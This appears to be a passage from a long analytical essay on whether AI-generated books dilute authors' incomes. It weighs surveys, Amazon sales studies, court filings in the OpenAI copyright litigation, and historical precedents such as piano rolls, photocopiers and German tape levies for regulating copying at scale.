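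When AI books take a tenth of everyone's reading, total reading doesn't change, so a fund tied to total reading doesn't make up for an author's loss. Imitation could affect how much she loses, because a novel that feels like hers is more likely to draw readers from her than from other authors.

An author claiming this kind of loss in court would have to say which one she had suffered. The fixed-fund loss fits the word "dilution" better than anything else in the debate, but it depends on a budget decision at Amazon, which the authors in New York are not suing. To prove it, she would need to know how large the fund would have been without the AI books, and only Amazon could tell her.

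Human writers have also diluted the fund. Before July 2015, Amazon paid a flat amount for each borrowed book once the reader had read a tenth of it, and some authors published very short books to collect more of these payments. Amazon switched to paying by the page, and some authors then padded their books with old material. Amazon capped payment at 3,000 pages per book and later banned the padding. It dealt with both problems through its own terms rather than copyright law.

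### Commissioned and freelance work

According to the Authors Guild, most full-time authors earn about half of their writing income from work other than books, including editing, teaching, speaking, copywriting and journalism. Models can replace some of this work without imitating anyone in particular, because a company that needs a short product description, for example, will take any competent prose.

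The best evidence comes from online marketplaces where clients hire freelancers, and it covers the first months after ChatGPT appeared. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers who sold writing and similar services on Upwork got about 2% fewer jobs a month than those in less affected fields, and that their monthly earnings fell by about 5%. Freelancers with good records fared no better. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that within eight months, job advertisements for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to those for work that depends on manual skills, with writing falling the most, by about 30%.

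Earnings fell by 5% and advertisements by 30%. Part of the gap is probably due to repeat clients, who keep hiring a freelancer they know without advertising. If so, the loss falls first on people trying to enter the trade. Both studies measured the effect of models far weaker than today's.

ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026) has more recent figures, from 573 British copywriters. The median income was £33,000 for freelancers and £48,000 for copywriters employed by companies. Clients, colleagues or employers required 35% of respondents to use AI, nearly twice the share a year earlier. Only 5% of employed copywriters were thinking of going freelance, a sharp drop from earlier surveys. The survey can't show how much work has disappeared, because it leaves out people who have stopped working as copywriters.

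A company that has bought all rights to five years of a freelancer's blog posts can fine-tune a model on them and use it to replace her, publishing new posts in the voice she created for the company. This imitates one identifiable writer from her own texts, but it is lawful under almost any view of copyright because the company owns the posts it copied.

Literary novelists depend heavily on such work. The Guild's full-time literary authors earned a median of $5,000 from books and $13,500 in total, so a novelist whose style a model can copy for $81 may lose more income to chatbots that write brochures than to imitations of their novels. Clementine Collett, who ran the Cambridge study of novelists, says that copywriting and translation, on which most authors rely, are "rapidly drying up due to generative AI".

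### Losses writers report and losses they expect

Collett surveyed 258 published British novelists between February and May 2025, 90% of whom had traditional publishers. Of these, 39% said that generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) lists competition from AI-generated books and imitations sold under real authors' names as sources of the reported losses, and the university's account adds the loss of other work that had supported novelists. The 39% therefore includes novelists who lost work such as copywriting as well as those who lost readers, and it doesn't measure how much either group lost.

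An earlier survey also found that expected losses were more common than actual ones. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, found that 36% of translators had already lost work to generative AI, and that 65% of fiction writers expected it to reduce their future income, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). The translators' figure is stronger evidence because translators usually know when a publisher has withdrawn a commission, while novelists whose sales fall have to guess why.

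A much higher figure appeared in early 2026. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* describes a report by the Society of Authors and other creators' organisations in which 86% of authors said AI had already reduced their earnings, and 57% said their career was no longer sustainable. Models improved a great deal in the months between the two surveys, but probably not enough to more than double the share of writers losing money. The organisations published the 86% figure as part of a campaign for regulation, Publishers Weekly gives no sample size, and some of the report's other numbers match those of January 2024. Collett's 39% is the safer figure, although her respondents also judged for themselves what had caused their losses.

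Novelists and publishers in the Cambridge study shared Chhabria's view of who is most exposed. Two-thirds called romance authors "extremely threatened", and about 60% said the same of thriller and crime writers.

### Licences and the Anthropic settlement

Some writers now earn money by licensing their books for AI training. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its nonfiction authors $2,500 for each older book they let an AI company train on for three years, and kept the same amount. That is about $830 a year per book, a useful sum compared with the $2,000 that the median American author earned from books in 2022. But developers make such offers only for books they want, and most deals so far have involved nonfiction, scholarship or news.

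In a survey of 13,574 members of the UK's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), about 81% said they would welcome a collective licence, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. Only 7% of those who knew that AI developers had trained on their work had given permission.

The society's existing payments suggest that each writer might receive little from AI training licences. ALCS's *September 2026 distribution* (2026) reports that the society paid £12.4 million to 31,569 members, mostly from licences for copying in schools and businesses. The average was about £390, but 61% of members received between £10 and £100. Paying all 31,569 members £1,000 a year for AI training would take about two and a half times the September total.

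The largest payment to authors so far is the settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic, which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved on 20 July 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to AP (2026). An author with a traditional publisher usually shares the payment with it, and lawyers' fees are also deducted. The administrator was due to begin paying by 15 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026). If the claimants to a book disagree about the split, they have 60 days to send evidence, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

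Anthropic paid the settlement for its pirated copies, and none of the money compensates authors for imitation by Claude. Under the settlement, authors can still sue over Claude's outputs.

As a result, the payments do not depend on how much each writer has lost to AI books. A self-published romance author with ten qualifying titles would receive about $30,000 before fees, nearly a year's median book income for a full-time author in her genre, even if her sales had never fallen. A romance author whose books were not in the pirate collections would receive nothing, however much income she had lost to AI-generated romances. The settlement also covered only books with a timely US copyright registration. Some authors then discovered that their publishers had never registered their books. The Authors Guild's *Survey Results Detail Publishers’ Failure to Register Authors’ Copyrights* (2026) reports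 a survey of its members about the problem.

### Writers who use the models

Writers can also make money by using the models. A third of the novelists in the Cambridge study used them, mostly to look things up, and about 8% used AI to edit text they had written themselves. Of the novelists surveyed, 97% were extremely negative about AI writing whole novels.

The romance writer Coral Hart has no such objection. In a video interview with the *New York Times*, she generated a whole book in 45 minutes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 counts 216 of her novels, fewer than other reports do, and says that she wrote the first 96 without AI. It also gives sales figures from the Chakrabarty group's study of self-published genre fiction. The highest-earning pen name brought in $1.7 million from eight books, before Amazon took its share. Among books that were more than a quarter machine-written, the bestseller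 sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000.

Few writers who use AI earn anything like that, but those earnings are why others try. In the same study, 287 of the 385 author names that kept publishing heavily after their first AI book later raised their monthly output further. But the U.S. Copyright Office will not register text that a machine wrote, so rivals may be free to copy the generated parts of these writers' novels, and the writers would have little to license.

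Using a model to write more may raise one writer's income without raising everyone's. In the Kindle Unlimited example, a writer who used a model to double her output, and so doubled her pages read to 2 million, would earn $10,000 if total reading stayed the same. If every writer doubled their output and subscribers had no more time to read, each would earn $5,000 on average, as before, but would have twice as many books to edit and advertise. If readers also spread their reading evenly over the available titles, a writer who kept to her old pace would have half as many pages read as before and earn $2,500.

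## What book sales since 2023 show

Surveys of writers can't separate the effect of AI books from everything else that affects their careers. Two teams have tried to measure the effect more directly on Amazon, which sells more than two-thirds of the world's e-books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, concluded that AI books had helped readers a little without pushing out established authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied self-published genre fiction and concluded that AI books were diluting the market for novels. Neither team measured writers' earnings, so the two conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

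### Counting the new books

The economists Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's advanced search page to count monthly English-language e-book releases in each of its 30 categories from 2020 to 2025. The total held at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. The annual total rose by a slightly smaller factor, from 1.29 million books in 2022 to 3.08 million in 2025.

Nonfiction releases grew fastest. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, travel releases grew ninefold and self-help fivefold. Romance and mystery roughly tripled, while general literature and fiction grew by about 30%. The early part of the surge does not appear in official records, because many self-publishers neither register copyright nor get ISBNs, the book trade's identification numbers. Copyright registrations for literary works barely changed between 2020 and 2024, and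 the number of new ISBNs fell between 2023 and 2024.

The economists estimated how many of the new books contained AI text by running 1,000-word previews of 48,193 titles through Pangram, the detector that flagged *Shy Girl*. They counted a title as an AI book if Pangram flagged any part of the preview. Almost no books released before 2023 were AI books, but the share was 23% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. Subtracting AI books leaves between 1.2 million and 1.5 million human-written books each year, about as many as in 2022. That number would probably have changed more if the detector were badly wrong.

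### How much people read them

Reimers and Waldfogel couldn't observe sales, so they used the number of customer ratings each book had received by April 2026. Newer books have had less time to collect ratings, so the economists scaled the counts up to estimate each book's total after six years. When they checked the method against sales estimates for older e-books, the correlation between ratings and sales was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after about seven months. That is good enough for comparing thousands of books, but ratings are a poor guide to revenue, since a 99-cent novel can collect as many as a $9.99 one.

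AI books received 61% fewer ratings than human-written books released in the same category and month. They also had lower star ratings and worse sales ranks.

To see why, the economists looked at individual authors in eight small categories, including fantasy, romantasy (a blend of romance and fantasy) and mysteries with women detectives. The ratings gap there narrowed from 89% in 2023 to 78% in 2025. Most of the gap came from differences in which authors used AI. More than 40% of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had started earlier. Among the earlier group, the less successful authors used AI more.

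When the same author published books with and without AI, the AI books still received fewer ratings, by 35% in 2023 and 29% in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the narrowing gap to better models, but the change is well within the statistical error. The safer conclusion is therefore that AI books are catching up mainly because better authors have started to use AI.

### Seven percent for readers

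Many extra books can benefit readers even if most are poor, because a few will be good. The economists estimated this benefit as consumer surplus, the value people get from a purchase beyond what they pay for it. They treated ratings as sales in a standard model of demand, in which each reader chooses one of the year's new books or none. They calculated the surplus with all the books on sale, and again with the AI books removed. The AI books raised the surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

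The 7.2% figure for 2025 depends on how readily readers swap one book for another, and ranges from 3.2% to 9.8% under different assumptions. The low end assumes that books are close substitutes. An AI book then takes most of its readers from other books, so readers gain little and human authors lose more.

Reimers and Waldfogel do not report the loss to authors, but it can be roughly estimated from their figures. AI books accounted for about 12% of the use of 2025's new books. Under the economists' main assumption, nearly half of that came from readers who would otherwise have chosen another new book. Human-written releases therefore had around 5% or 6% fewer readers than they would have had without AI books, and between 3% and 10% fewer under the other assumptions. These losses are estimates from the model, not observations. The model also assumes that human authors would have written the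 same books with or without AI books, so if falling sales led some to stop, it overstates what readers gained.

### Established authors publish more

Reimers and Waldfogel tested for displacement with a complete list of the 479,650 books released in the eight small categories between 2008 and 2025. They grouped authors by the month of their first book, from 2010 to 2022, and compared each group's output with the usual output at that career stage. Output was steady until the middle of 2023 and rose from 2024. They note that, by contrast, several studies of image-making found that human artists cut their output after image generators arrived.

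In this test, displacement means publishing fewer books. A novelist who earns less from each book may well write more of them, and would then appear to be thriving. Some of the extra output may also be AI text by established authors, and a few prolific authors can keep a group's total up after others have quit. The result is good evidence against the fear that established authors have already stopped writing in large numbers, but it doesn't show whether they are earning a living.

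### Fourteen thousand genre novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied self-published genre novels because they expected trouble in that market. They drew a random sample of romances, thrillers, fantasies and other genre titles released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out those that had hardly sold. A large publisher supplied daily sales, prices and rankings up to June 2026, and 14,419 books had usable data.

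They ran the full text of every book through Pangram and sorted the books into three groups.

| Share of the text that Pangram flagged | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to a quarter | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than a quarter | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, then, a book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as one with none. These shares cover each book's pre-orders and roughly its first three months on sale. The pattern holds at other cutoffs for AI text. For example, books that were more than half AI text made up 15% of titles and 7.1% of revenue.

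Books with substantial AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026, a rapid rise that the averages don't show. The researchers also ranked the sampled books in each genre every week. By the end of the period, books with some AI text held about 40% of the top 25 places.

These rankings include only the sampled books, all published since January 2023, so they differ from Amazon's own bestseller lists, which also include older novels. They still show that some people buy AI fiction. Many readers presumably didn't know they were buying it, since none of the 14,419 books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

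### A catalogue that starts near zero

In the study, the catalogue grew 38.3-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. This comparison is the study's weakest evidence of dilution because the sample contains no book published before January 2023. The first quarter therefore has only about 375 titles, and each later quarter's releases add to the total. If self-publishers had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would still have grown 13-fold.

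Even without AI, the catalogue would have grown faster than revenue, because most novels sell best when they are new. Suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later quarter. In the first quarter, the average book on sale earns $1,000. By the thirteenth, the average has fallen to $169 because most of the books on sale are old, although no author is worse off.

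The researchers also compared books at the same age, which avoids this problem. For each year's releases, they divided launch revenue by the number of titles that sold at least one copy. This revenue per title was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight genres and rose by 35% in the other, which combined fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror.

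The result for books without AI text matters most. A fall in revenue per title across all books could happen because low-earning AI books pulled down the average, without anybody losing a sale. The researchers argue that the fall among human-written books rules out this explanation.

### Other ways the average could fall

It rules out only part of the problem, because the researchers did not follow the same authors from 2023 to 2025. The human-written novels of 2025 may include more books by beginners, who usually earn less. That would lower the average even if every established novelist earned as much as before. Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that established authors are publishing more suggests another cause, harder competition among human writers.

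Detector errors could also lower the average. In tests, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. False flags have little effect here. If each passage had a 0.04% chance of being wrongly flagged, a human-written novel with 300 passages would have about an 11% chance of at least one false flag. That would move it into the middle group but could hardly put it in the top one.

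Undetected AI text, such as the fine-tuned output that an older version of Pangram missed, is a bigger concern because it leaves AI books in the group classified as human. But AI books earned about half as much on average, so undetected ones would have to make up about a fifth of that group to lower its average earnings per title by 10%.

Ordinary market changes are harder to rule out. Prices may have fallen, advertising may have become more expensive, or readers may have turned to older books or other entertainment. Revenue per title rose in all three groups between 2023 and 2024, then fell in 2025. AI books were already spreading quickly in 2024, so steady crowding doesn't explain that year's rise. A few bestsellers can also move the average, especially in science fiction, the smallest genre, which has only about 450 books in the sample.

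The best way to address these possibilities would be a control group of similar books that did not face competition from AI, but the study has none. The researchers use fantasy as a partial substitute because AI reached it latest and least. Revenue per title rose in fantasy, and they argue that it should have fallen there too if a general decline in the book market had caused the losses. This is a reasonable argument, but it rests on one genre, which was also fashionable.

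In the months and genres with the fewest AI books, books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places, compared with about 63% in those with the most. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since more AI books in a genre means more competition for the same 25 places. Human authors could sell as many copies as before and still lose places. The researchers describe their comparisons as associational, meaning that AI books and lower earnings occurred together, not that one caused the other.

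### Coral Hart and the missing sales

The best-known example of this kind of publishing is the romance novelist Coral Hart. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that she released more than 200 romances in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. That is about 250 copies a title, and an ordinary publisher would count a book with those sales as a failure. The most successful AI book in the study outsold all of hers combined. Her business works only because each book takes her so little time. An author who spends six months on a novel cannot live on 250 sales.

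The example also shows why dilution is hard to prove from anyone's accounts. If half of Hart's buyers would otherwise have bought another writer's romance, and those 25,000 lost sales were spread evenly across 5,000 writers, each would have lost five copies that year, too few to notice. With a thousand publishers like Hart, each writer would lose 5,000 copies, enough to end many careers.

Few people work at Hart's pace. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 author names after their first book with substantial AI text, and 439 of them did not publish another in the period studied. Only 311 raised their monthly output. The most active quarter of those who continued produced about 60% of the later AI books. The researchers counted names on covers, so they would count Hart's 21 pen names as 21 authors, and output is probably more concentrated than these figures show.

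### The order of 6 October

Chakrabarty was also an expert for the authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and they had planned to use the study in court. The companies asked Judge Stein to exclude it, alleging that the authors' lawyers had funded the work. The authors and the researchers denied this in sworn declarations. On 2 October 2026 the authors gave notice that they would no longer rely on the study.

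Four days later Judge Stein granted the companies' motion in a single paragraph, "without opposition", according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). He struck a supplemental report by another of the authors' experts, Michael Lasinski, and barred the authors in the class actions from citing or relying on the study. He did not decide whether the study's methods were sound or who had paid for it, and he did not exclude other evidence of market harm.

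The order is therefore a setback for the plaintiffs but not a judgment on the research, whose figures should be scrutinized as closely as before. Outsiders will find them hard to check because the sales data belong to a publisher that does not allow their release. Publishers also have an interest in the result.

Even if the study were still in evidence, it would not match the lawsuit well. Fair use concerns the market for the copied works, and many of the novels in the study were published after July 2024, when the newest model in the case, GPT-4o mini, came out, so none of the models can have learned from them. The study could still help the authors by showing how AI books affect a genre, but they would have to argue separately that their own older books were affected in the same way.

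### The defendants' sales figures

OpenAI and Microsoft have looked at the sales of the plaintiffs' books. Gregory Leonard, an economist hired by OpenAI, found no systematic decline in sales after OpenAI's products appeared and no significant effect on prices (OpenAI, 2026). He also found no significant difference in sales trends between more than 100 of the plaintiffs' books and a control group of books that OpenAI had not used for training.

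Leonard's control group is well suited to testing whether training on a particular book hurts that book's sales, for instance because people ask ChatGPT for its contents, but it is badly suited to measuring dilution. If generated thrillers take readers from all thrillers, they hurt the ones OpenAI copied and the ones it didn't by about the same amount, so comparing the two groups shows no difference however large the loss. Leonard also left out some of the plaintiffs' books, partly because they sold too few copies, and dilution would probably affect books with modest sales first.

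Microsoft cites another economist, Catherine Tucker, who argues that more books do not automatically reduce demand for existing ones. The company adds that some plaintiffs have conceded that they don't expect readers to prefer AI books to theirs. The playwright David Henry Hwang testified that he did not believe the models were hurting the market for his plays. Microsoft also cites research in which the overwhelming majority of consumers said they would not buy an AI-generated book, even at a much lower price. Yet AI books had reached 20% of sales in the genre fiction sample by 2026. People may buy such books without knowing it, because nothing on the page identifies them as AI-generated.

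In a filing of 23 November, Microsoft added that print sales of 125 of the plaintiffs' books, all published before 2017, had declined more slowly after ChatGPT and Copilot appeared than before, according to Entangled Text. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in sales, because the decline should have become steeper if many readers had begun to replace these authors' books with ChatGPT.

One would expect the decline to slow as the books aged anyway, at least if Microsoft measured it in copies. A novel that sells 10,000 copies and loses a fifth of its sales every year loses 2,000 copies in the next year, then 1,600, then 1,280. American print sales also jumped during the pandemic and fell back in 2022, so the years before ChatGPT are an unusual baseline.

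The bigger limitation is the choice of books. AI fiction competes mostly in e-books and through the rankings that help shoppers find something new. Print copies of novels that were already established by 2017 face very little of that competition, so Microsoft's figure could be right even if new self-published romances are earning less. The figure still matters a lot in this lawsuit, because it covers the books the plaintiffs say OpenAI copied. If sales of those books are holding up, the plaintiffs would have to show that future harm is likely, which the statute allows because it refers to the "potential market".

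### Where the two studies agree

Reimers and Waldfogel and Chakrabarty and colleagues used the same detector on different parts of Amazon and measured success in different ways.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | All kinds of e-book, 2020 to 2025 | Self-published genre fiction, 2023 to early 2026 |
| What counts as an AI book | Any AI text in a 1,000-word preview | More than a quarter of the full text |
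| Measure of success | Customer ratings | Copies sold and price |
| AI books' share of titles | 53% in 2025 | 20% over the whole period |
| Human-written books | Average use roughly steady | Revenue per title down in seven of eight genres |
| Established authors | Publishing more | Not followed separately |

The two teams report very different shares of AI titles, but Chakrabarty and colleagues dropped books that hardly sold, used a stricter definition and left out nonfiction, where AI text is most common. The teams' figures for the use of AI books are close. The economists' figures imply that AI books had about 12% of the use of new books in 2025, and AI books had 12.1% of launch sales in the genre fiction sample across the whole period. Both teams found that the typical AI book does badly, but that the combined share of AI books is growing quickly.

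They do disagree about human-written books. Reimers and Waldfogel found that average use of these books stayed roughly constant through 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a general fall in revenue from them. The difference between measuring use and measuring revenue may explain some of the disagreement. If romance writers cut their prices to compete, readers could buy and rate as many of their books as before while revenue fell. Reimers and Waldfogel also averaged the logarithms of ratings, which reflects the typical book, whereas average revenue depends heavily on bestsellers. If human-written bestsellers sold less or became rarer, revenue per title could fall while the typical book did no worse.

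The most important difference is between earnings per book and an author's total earnings. For example, a hypothetical novelist publishes two books in 2023 and earns $6,000 from each, then publishes three in 2025 and earns $4,000 from each. Reimers and Waldfogel would record a 50% increase in her output, and Chakrabarty and colleagues would record a one-third fall in revenue per title. Her income is $12,000 in both years, though she now writes an extra book to earn it. If she earned $3,000 a book in 2025, her income would fall to $9,000, and at $5,000 a book it would rise to $15,000. In all three cases, the two studies would record higher output and lower revenue per book, whether her income stayed the same, fell or rose.

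### The same authors over time

The missing data are the incomes of the same authors over several years, compared by how much AI competition each faced. The best source would be Amazon's royalty records for people who were publishing before ChatGPT, say from 2019 onwards. The records would need to combine sales with Kindle Unlimited payments, which the publisher's data could not separate, and subtract each author's advertising costs. They would also need to include people who stopped publishing, since those who continued do not represent the whole profession.

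Researchers would then measure each author's exposure as the share of new books in her niche that contain substantial AI text. AI text reached some kinds of romance well before others, so researchers could compare niches over time. If the incomes of sports romance and cosy mystery writers had moved together until 2022, then diverged as AI books arrived in only one of the niches, that would be much stronger evidence that AI books reduced incomes than a fall in a genre's average. If incomes fell equally in both, the cause would more likely be something that affected all authors, such as higher advertising prices. Authors who use AI would need a separate analysis, because their extra output would otherwise hide the effect of everyone else's.

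The hours each author worked matter too, because an author who has to write more books to earn the same income is earning less per hour. Amazon does not record hours and has not published royalty data at this level. But writers can download their own sales and royalty reports, so an organisation such as the Authors Guild could collect these from several thousand members and give them to researchers who are not paid by either side of the lawsuit.

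## What a rule based on scale would have to specify

Even if royalty records one day proved that generated books had cut authors' incomes, judges or legislators would still need a rule for how much imitation is too much. They have written such rules before, when a new machine made an old kind of copying cheap.

### Player pianos

A player piano pulls a roll of punched paper over a row of air ducts, and each hole sounds a note. By 1902 Americans were using at least 70,000 of these instruments, and manufacturers were making a million or more rolls a year. A music publisher sued one of the companies over two songs and lost in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908). Justice William Day wrote for the Supreme Court that a copy of a song had to be something people could read, and that even skilled roll makers could not read the holes as music. He accepted that the companies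 might be using music without paying for it, but left that to Congress.

Congress responded a year later with the Copyright Act of 1909, which gave composers a limited right over mechanical reproduction. Once a composer had allowed one company to put a song on rolls, any other company could do the same for two cents a roll. Legislators feared that Aeolian, the largest roll maker, would otherwise monopolize popular music through exclusive contracts.

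Congress acted because the trade had grown. Music boxes had played tunes for decades, and nobody had treated them as infringing. But the rule had no threshold, so a manufacturer owed two cents on the first roll as well as the millionth, and no composer had to prove a lost sale. The rate stayed at two cents until 1978, by which time consumer prices had risen roughly sevenfold.

### Photocopiers

In 1970 the library of the US National Institutes of Health photocopied about 930,000 pages of journal articles for researchers. Williams & Wilkins, which published some of the journals, sued the government. In 1973 the Court of Claims ruled, by four votes to three, that the copying was fair use, partly because the publisher had not proved that it was losing money. A dissenting judge objected to copying on "a scale so vast" that it exceeded the output of many small publishers. The Supreme Court split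 evenly in 1975, which left the ruling in place.

Congress then addressed the volume of copying in the Copyright Act of 1976. Section 108(g) allows a library to make single copies on "isolated and unrelated" occasions but not to copy systematically. Congress's notes on the section, in WashU's *17 U.S.C. §108*, apply the same distinction to company libraries, which may not collect so many photocopies that the copies replace subscriptions.

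The statute gives no number. An earlier government study, reprinted on the website Digital Law Online, had raised the possibility of a code of practice worked out between libraries and publishers. A federal commission eventually supplied guidelines, under which a library may request up to five articles a year from the last five years of any one journal. This gave librarians a figure they could follow, which could be changed without a new act of Congress.

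The Second Circuit drew a similar line in the Texaco case. The evidence concerned eight articles that one chemist had photocopied for his files, but Texaco employed several hundred researchers who did the same. The court limited its ruling to "institutional, systematic, archival multiplication of copies" and suggested that a person who copied an article for their own research might well not infringe. The case is Judge Stein's best authority for treating an institution's copying differently from one person's.

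### Tape recorders

West German manufacturers began selling tape recorders to consumers in the early 1950s. Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright scholar, describes the resulting dispute in *Copyright and the Challenge of the New*, edited by Sherman and Wiseman (2012). GEMA, the collecting society for composers, wanted every owner of a recorder to buy a licence. The manufacturers answered that the German copyright act of 1901 allowed anyone to make copies for personal use.

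Legal scholars disagreed, and their arguments would fit the present dispute. Eduard Reimer thought people were free to copy at home, whether with a pen or the most modern machine. Eugen Ulmer thought the machine mattered, because it let private people make copies that had once required a factory. The Federal Supreme Court sided with Ulmer in 1955. It reasoned that the legislators of 1901 had meant to help poor musicians who copied sheet music by hand, and could not have imagined perfect recordings that took no skill. It therefore refused to apply the exemption to tape, although the wording seemed to cover it.

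The ruling did little for composers at first. By the mid-1960s Germans had bought about three million recorders, but only about 5,000 owners had taken out GEMA's licence, at 10 or 12 marks a year. GEMA asked for an order requiring manufacturers to obtain buyers' names from the shops. The court refused in 1964, because the German constitution protects the home, and suggested that manufacturers might pay a lump sum instead. The copyright act of 1965 made home taping lawful and charged manufacturers a levy of up to 5% of a recorder's factory price. More than 40 countries now have similar levies.

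In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in Sony v. Universal (1984) that recording television programmes to watch later was fair use. Millions of households were copying whole programmes, but that number made no difference because the film studios had not shown that the copying harmed them.

### When cost does the work of a rule

In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) argues that law is not the main protection for people's privacy. Physical and technological barriers also regulate what people do. Some are explicit, such as a fence. Others are latent, meaning that they protect people although nobody put them up for that purpose. For example, when court files existed only on paper, a curious neighbour had to travel to the courthouse and spend an afternoon searching. Once the files are online, they are no more public in law than before, but the people named in them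 have lost a protection that no legislature decided to remove.

Surden wrote about privacy, but his argument applies easily to writers. Copyright left their styles free to imitate when a good imitation took talent and months of work. That difficulty gave novelists a protection that was not written into law, and language models have removed it.

The Supreme Court reasoned along these lines in Carpenter v. United States (2018), where investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone company. Anyone may watch a man walk down a street, but following him for a long period used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". The Court held that obtaining even seven days of the records was a search, for which the police generally need a warrant.

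### What the machines multiplied

Most of these precedents are weak models for a rule about style, because the machines copied something the author had created, which copyright protected or later came to protect. A piano roll played the composer's own melody, a photocopy reproduced the whole article, and a tape reproduced the recording. Nobody suggested that a roll maker should owe a composer two cents for a new song in that composer's style.

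The precedents are more useful on training. A developer that copies hundreds of thousands of books is copying systematically, as Texaco was. But Texaco's photocopies saved it from buying extra subscriptions, and a taped song could replace the sale of a record. A training copy of a book that the developer has bought replaces no obvious sale. A pirated copy does replace a sale, but Judge Alsup could rule against pirated copies without considering how many there were.

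Carpenter is closer in one respect, because each observation was lawful and only the total was not. But the suspect in that case had a constitutional right against the government, and the ruling limited what the police could do. A limit on imitations would restrict people who write, and they would be the ones invoking the Constitution.

The German court's method is a good test of Surden's argument. That court looked for the reason behind an old freedom and found that the new machine fell outside it. Judges left style free so that later writers could build on earlier work, and there is little sign that they did so because imitation was slow. Letting many more people use the freedom does not obviously defeat that purpose. Authors can reply that judges could be generous only because imitation was slow, whether or not they ever mentioned it. That is a fair reason for Congress to reconsider the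 rule, but a weak one for a judge to change it alone.

### What a drafter would have to decide

The most basic decision is whether to cover training a model, generating text with it or selling the text. This largely settles who is liable, because developers train models, users generate text, and publishers or self-published authors sell it. A rule for users would need somebody to read their prompts, and the German experience suggests that people will neither volunteer nor accept being watched. Developers and shops are easier to find than users.

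The drafter must then choose what to count and where to set the limit. Candidates include books copied, words generated, titles sold and copies sold. Words generated is a poor measure because most of what people get from ChatGPT is not fiction. Titles are easy to count, but a 90,000-word novel and a 20-page story each count as one.

A rule based on scale is harder to apply to people who write with AI than to those who don't. Setting the threshold at more than half machine-written, instead of more than a quarter, would exclude a quarter of the AI books in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample of genre fiction. The share of machine-written text is also a crude measure of authorship. A novelist who plans every scene in detail and has a model write the sentences may have contributed more than one who writes every word of a novel with a formulaic plot.

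A rule also has to specify who must prove harm. It could require each author to show lost sales, as Judge Chhabria did, or presume harm once a developer or publisher passed some threshold and let the defendant prove otherwise. In Sony the Supreme Court said that judges could presume harm from commercial copying. Ten years later, in Campbell, it limited that presumption to plain duplication. A presumption of dilution would therefore probably have to come from Congress.

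The remedy can matter more than any other part of the rule. Publishers assert 10.8 million works in the New York litigation, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If each work qualified separately for the usual minimum of $750, the total would be $8.1 billion, regardless of how many readers the publishers had lost. An injunction would be harsher for both users and developers. A fee set by statute, like the two cents a roll, is easier to predict but less closely related to anyone's loss.

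### Limits from the Constitution and from treaties

The First Amendment almost certainly forbids Congress to cap the number of novels a person may publish, because a cap would restrict speech directly. A fee on publishing more than a set number is also risky, because it would look much like a tax that the Supreme Court struck down in Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983). Minnesota had taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth a year, so only a handful of publishers paid. The Court ruled against the tax because it singled out the press and fell on a few large papers. A rule on copying books is safer, since Congress has always regulated copying.

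TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, sets another limit. Under Article 9(2), "copyright protection shall extend to expressions and not to ideas". A country that extended copyright to style would find this hard to reconcile with the treaty. The treaty would constrain it less if it created a separate right against impersonation or charged a levy outside copyright.

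The same treaty contains the three-step test, which EU law repeats. An exception to copyright must cover only certain special cases, must not conflict with a work's "normal exploitation" and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In 2000 a WTO panel applied this test to a 1998 exception in the US Copyright Act, which still lets restaurants and bars smaller than 3,750 square feet, and shops smaller than 2,000, play music from the radio without paying. The panel ruled against the exception, partly because it covered most American bars and restaurants and nearly half of American shops.

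The panel also held that an exempt use conflicts with normal exploitation if it competes with the ways owners usually make money from the work. A European novelist could use that reading against the EU's exception for text and data mining, which developers rely on for training. She would argue that a developer who copies her thrillers to build a machine that writes thrillers is competing with her ordinary sales. Senftleben answers that the machine's thrillers do not exploit her work at all if they take only her style. The Court of Justice has not settled the point.

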